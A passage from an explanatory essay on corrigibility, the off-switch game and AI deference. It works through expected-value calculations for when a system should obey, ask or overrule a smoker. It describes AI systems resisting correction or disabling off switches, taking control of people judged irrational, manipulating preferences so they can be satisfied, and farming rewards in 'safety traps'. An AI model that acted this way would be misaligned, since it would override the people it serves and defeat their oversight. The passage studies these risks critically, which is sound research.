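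A wrong model can reverse this result. Suppose an assistant compares supermarkets only by price and distance, and assumes that people want both to be low. The smoker asks for directions to a supermarket that is more expensive and further away than the one on her street, because the nearer one sells cigarettes by the till. No weights on price and distance can explain her request, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and directs her to the nearer one. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

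The effect of misjudging how often people slip depends on the robot's method. One simple method picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If the robot assumes the wrong β, all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The ideal Bayesian robot does best when its model is correct, but it is more fragile when the model is wrong because it also uses prior expectations about the weights. A wrong β makes it rely on her orders too much or too little compared with those expectations.

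Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often the simple method, using one order at a time, would have chosen the ordered action. Some set of weights can usually explain a single order, so the match should be nearly perfect. If it isn't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Under such a test, the smoker's repeated requests for the distant supermarket would be treated as evidence of a flaw in the assistant's model rather than in her judgement.

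They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience". But the test would not detect systematic errors. If the smoker orders cigarettes every evening, a high weight on cigarettes explains every order, so the robot would pass the test and keep buying them.

### A reason to leave the off switch alone

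A system that weighs orders could also weigh an order to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. With the numbers for the stop-smoking course and a person who never errs, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. A robot with the same goals as hers never does worse by waiting, and it expects to do better whenever it calculates that the action could either help or harm.

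The gain from waiting for a human's judgement shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot is 99% sure that the course would help, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9. If the judge is right only 98% of the time, waiting is worth 9.7, so the robot does better by acting without her.

When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

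gain from waiting = variance of the belief × responsiveness − size of the expected value × probability of being overruled

Responsiveness measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action for each extra unit it is worth to her. If she pressed the switch at random, responsiveness would be zero, and waiting for her decision could never help. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 2 units, and the person judges its value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 4. If the robot's belief has a standard deviation of 1, waiting loses about 0.5 units on average. If it has a standard deviation of 4, waiting gains about 0.3. The person is therefore worth consulting only if the robot is uncertain enough about the action's value.

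A system should sometimes not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But designers can't make a robot safe just by making it more uncertain. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

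In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended the analysis to robots that learn from people's preferences. In 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), they add that people forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently next time, which makes them look irrational and gives the robot less reason to defer to them. The researchers therefore argue for allowing preferences to be incomplete.

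Waiting for a person's decision may not be worthwhile if the robot knows things that she doesn't, even if she is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for.

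| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If all four cases are equally likely and the assistant always asks, the user should say yes only when she has the new system, for an average of 1. The assistant does better by running old code without asking and asking only about new code, for an average of 1.75. If it could tell her which code it has, she could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can tell a rational user everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her. But giving the user more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the assistant defer less.

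All these results assume that the robot is trying to serve the person's values, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes getting a robot to do this as a difficult open problem. The results also depend on the robot having a good model of her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about a person's rationality or values can still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot could learn about her values in some other way, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide.

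### Taking control of people judged irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that if a robot that serves someone's values should disobey her irrational orders, then by the same reasoning it should take control away from her if she is irrational. The smoker's orders often go against her wish to quit, so a system confident of that wish could have a reason to take over her bank card.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the objection more pressing. It models people who receive advice from an AI system but overlook how much it overlaps with what they already know. Once the system is accurate enough, it does better alone than the person does, with or without its advice. Systems that followed the calculation for the stop-smoking course would therefore overrule people more often as they improved.

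A system could also change what people choose and then count the new choices as their preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's mildest example, a system shows people manipulative advertisements and, when they buy the products, infers that they really like them. More extreme versions involve propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery. They say a system overrides someone's values when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values far less well than it could. By this definition, a system that makes the smoker crave cigarettes has overridden her wish to quit, even if she now buys them eagerly.

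This can happen even when the system is almost certain of someone's values. Suppose a system leaves a perfectly rational woman alone, and her life scores 40 by her own values. It could instead make her care only about something trivially easy, such as pressing a button, and her new life would score 100 by that standard and 39.5 by her old one. If the system assigns a 2% probability to her having valued button-pressing in this situation all along, the expected score from changing her is 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 39.5 = 40.7, slightly more than from leaving her alone. Since the system chooses her new values, it can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and barely lower her score by the old ones.

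If she is not perfectly rational, the system can gain even without such a trick, by turning her into someone who pursues her existing values perfectly. The definition of overriding allows this, and even counts leaving her as she is as overriding her values if the system could have made her more rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not capture self-determination or mental integrity, which most people would think such a system had violated.

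### Reasons to let people decide

One reply is that the calculation leaves out the value of people deciding for themselves. At q = 0.55, signing the smoker up after she has said no is worth about 1 unit on average. If she would lose more than 1 unit by being overruled, the system should obey. This would protect her in close cases like this one, but a sufficiently confident system could still overrule her when the stakes were high. Somebody also has to decide how much self-determination is worth, and a system that learned this value from her behaviour could first persuade her not to mind being overruled.

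Designers could instead give some instructions absolute priority. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose treating an instruction to shut down as infinitely more important than the task, so no benefit could justify ignoring it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an assistant with a small set of suitable utility functions will accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. These approaches don't depend on the system having the right amount of doubt. But a rule about obeying instructions doesn't protect the smoker from a system that influences which instructions she gives, so the system would also need a rule against manipulation.

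A system could also refuse harmful orders without acting on its own initiative. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model this on a guide dog that refuses to step into traffic. In their model, the dog gets a point for each harmful order it refuses and loses one for refusing a harmless order. If there is a safe route to the handler's destination, the best strategies for both lead there. But the dog could collect points forever in what they call a safety trap, where the handler can never reach the destination and every order is either harmful or useless. A system that earned points for each cigarette it refused to buy would likewise benefit if the smoker's cravings continued. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the dog knows which steps are harmful, but the smoker and her system might disagree about what is harmful.

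Chatbots face a milder version of the problem when someone asks for something unhealthy. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that an assistant should act in its user's interests, as a lawyer or trustee must. It concludes that an assistant asked for tips on the best vape should advise the user and respect her autonomy, without acting as a moral authority. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has the standing to define a good life for someone, whether the individual, their community, a company or a democratic institution, and leaves the question open.

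Another reason for restraint is that the system's estimate of q may be wrong. For a single decision, the system should use the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a two-thirds chance to q = 0.55 and a one-third chance to q = 0.8, the average is about 0.63, so it should obey her, even though it would ignore her if it used only the more likely value. Obeying her is also the smaller risk in this example, because if she does at least as well as chance, obeying loses at most 1 unit compared with ignoring her and can gain up to 4.

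For a system that is 95% sure the course would help, those figures become 4.5 and 0.5, so doubt about q matters less than doubt about the system's own confidence. Suppose a system is 90% sure the course would help, but the true chance is only 40%, and the smoker is right 80% of the time. Overruling her loses 2 units on average, while obeying her would gain 2. The problem would be worse if the system estimated her reliability from how often she agrees with it, because each objection would lower q and make the system more likely to dismiss the next one.

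The system can also ask before acting. At q = 0.8, an answer raises the expected value from 2 to 4, so asking is worthwhile if the time and annoyance it causes her amount to less than 2 units. At q = 0.55, no single answer would change the decision, so asking is pointless unless the system can find a better question. Benavoli and colleagues found that when asking lowers the robot's payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise a system for asking.

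Asking people about a plan is more useful if they can change it as well as approve or block it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motives from their interactions, suggests reducing paternalism by letting users edit the system's proposals. The smoker might reject the course but accept a version that starts after her exams.

### Questions people can answer reliably

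The value of q depends on the question as well as the person. The smoker may be little better than chance at predicting whether a course will work, but very good at saying whether she would rather attend on Tuesdays or Saturdays. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that people typically compare two options more easily and reliably than they score each one.

A common way to choose questions is to estimate how much the answer to each would reduce the system's uncertainty about the person's values. A question is useful if its answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the person's values. Suppose a system considers two accounts of the smoker's values equally likely. If she would answer yes to one question 95% of the time under the first account and 5% under the second, her answer would provide about 0.71 bits of information. If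 the figures for a vaguer question were 60% and 40%, her answer would provide about 0.03 bits, roughly 1/25 as much.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) looks for pairs of options that are similar enough for the comparison to be informative but different enough for people to answer confidently. In simulations from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a system needed 958 random questions to predict preferences with 10% error, 563 if it chose the questions expected to be most informative, and 413 if it concentrated on pairs near the boundary between preferring one option and preferring the other. When the test pairs were only moderately difficult, the last method needed about 50 questions. A system that only has to get the larger differences right can therefore ask far fewer questions.

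Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also help people to answer. They consider someone who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee by demonstrating the movement. She carefully keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays less attention to its distance from a person nearby. The robot's method has three steps:

1. Sort the features into those she taught well, those she taught poorly and those that don't matter, using the variation in her demonstrations and a language model's judgement of relevance.
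2. Keep what the robot learned about the first group, discard what it learned about the second, and assume that the third has almost no effect.
3. Choose pairs of movements whose comparison would be most informative, and tell her which features to focus on.

Discarding the misleading lessons makes the robot most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so it automatically asks about those. In simulations without the explanations, this improved the robot's performance over the standard method by 13% after five questions, and by 31% in the best case. In a study with 12 people who each answered ten questions per task, better questions and explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

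The study tested this under favourable conditions, since the researchers told participants what the robot should care about and gave the robot a correct list of the poorly taught features. The explanations also have a drawback. Someone who looks only at the distance to the person gives no information about how to weigh that against the distance to the laptop. In some simulations, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant liked balancing the features without guidance, and another didn't know how much to prioritise the feature the robot had named. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but leave the details to future work.

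Asking the smoker to focus on one thing could have the same effect. If the system asks only about tonight's craving, she can answer quickly and give the same answer every evening, but the system learns nothing about how she would trade relief against quitting. It could ask her to compare whole weeks instead, although she might answer less consistently. It could also ask on Sunday, when she isn't craving a cigarette, and again at the counter. If the answers differ, a system that followed whichever answers were more consistent could favor her craving over her plan.
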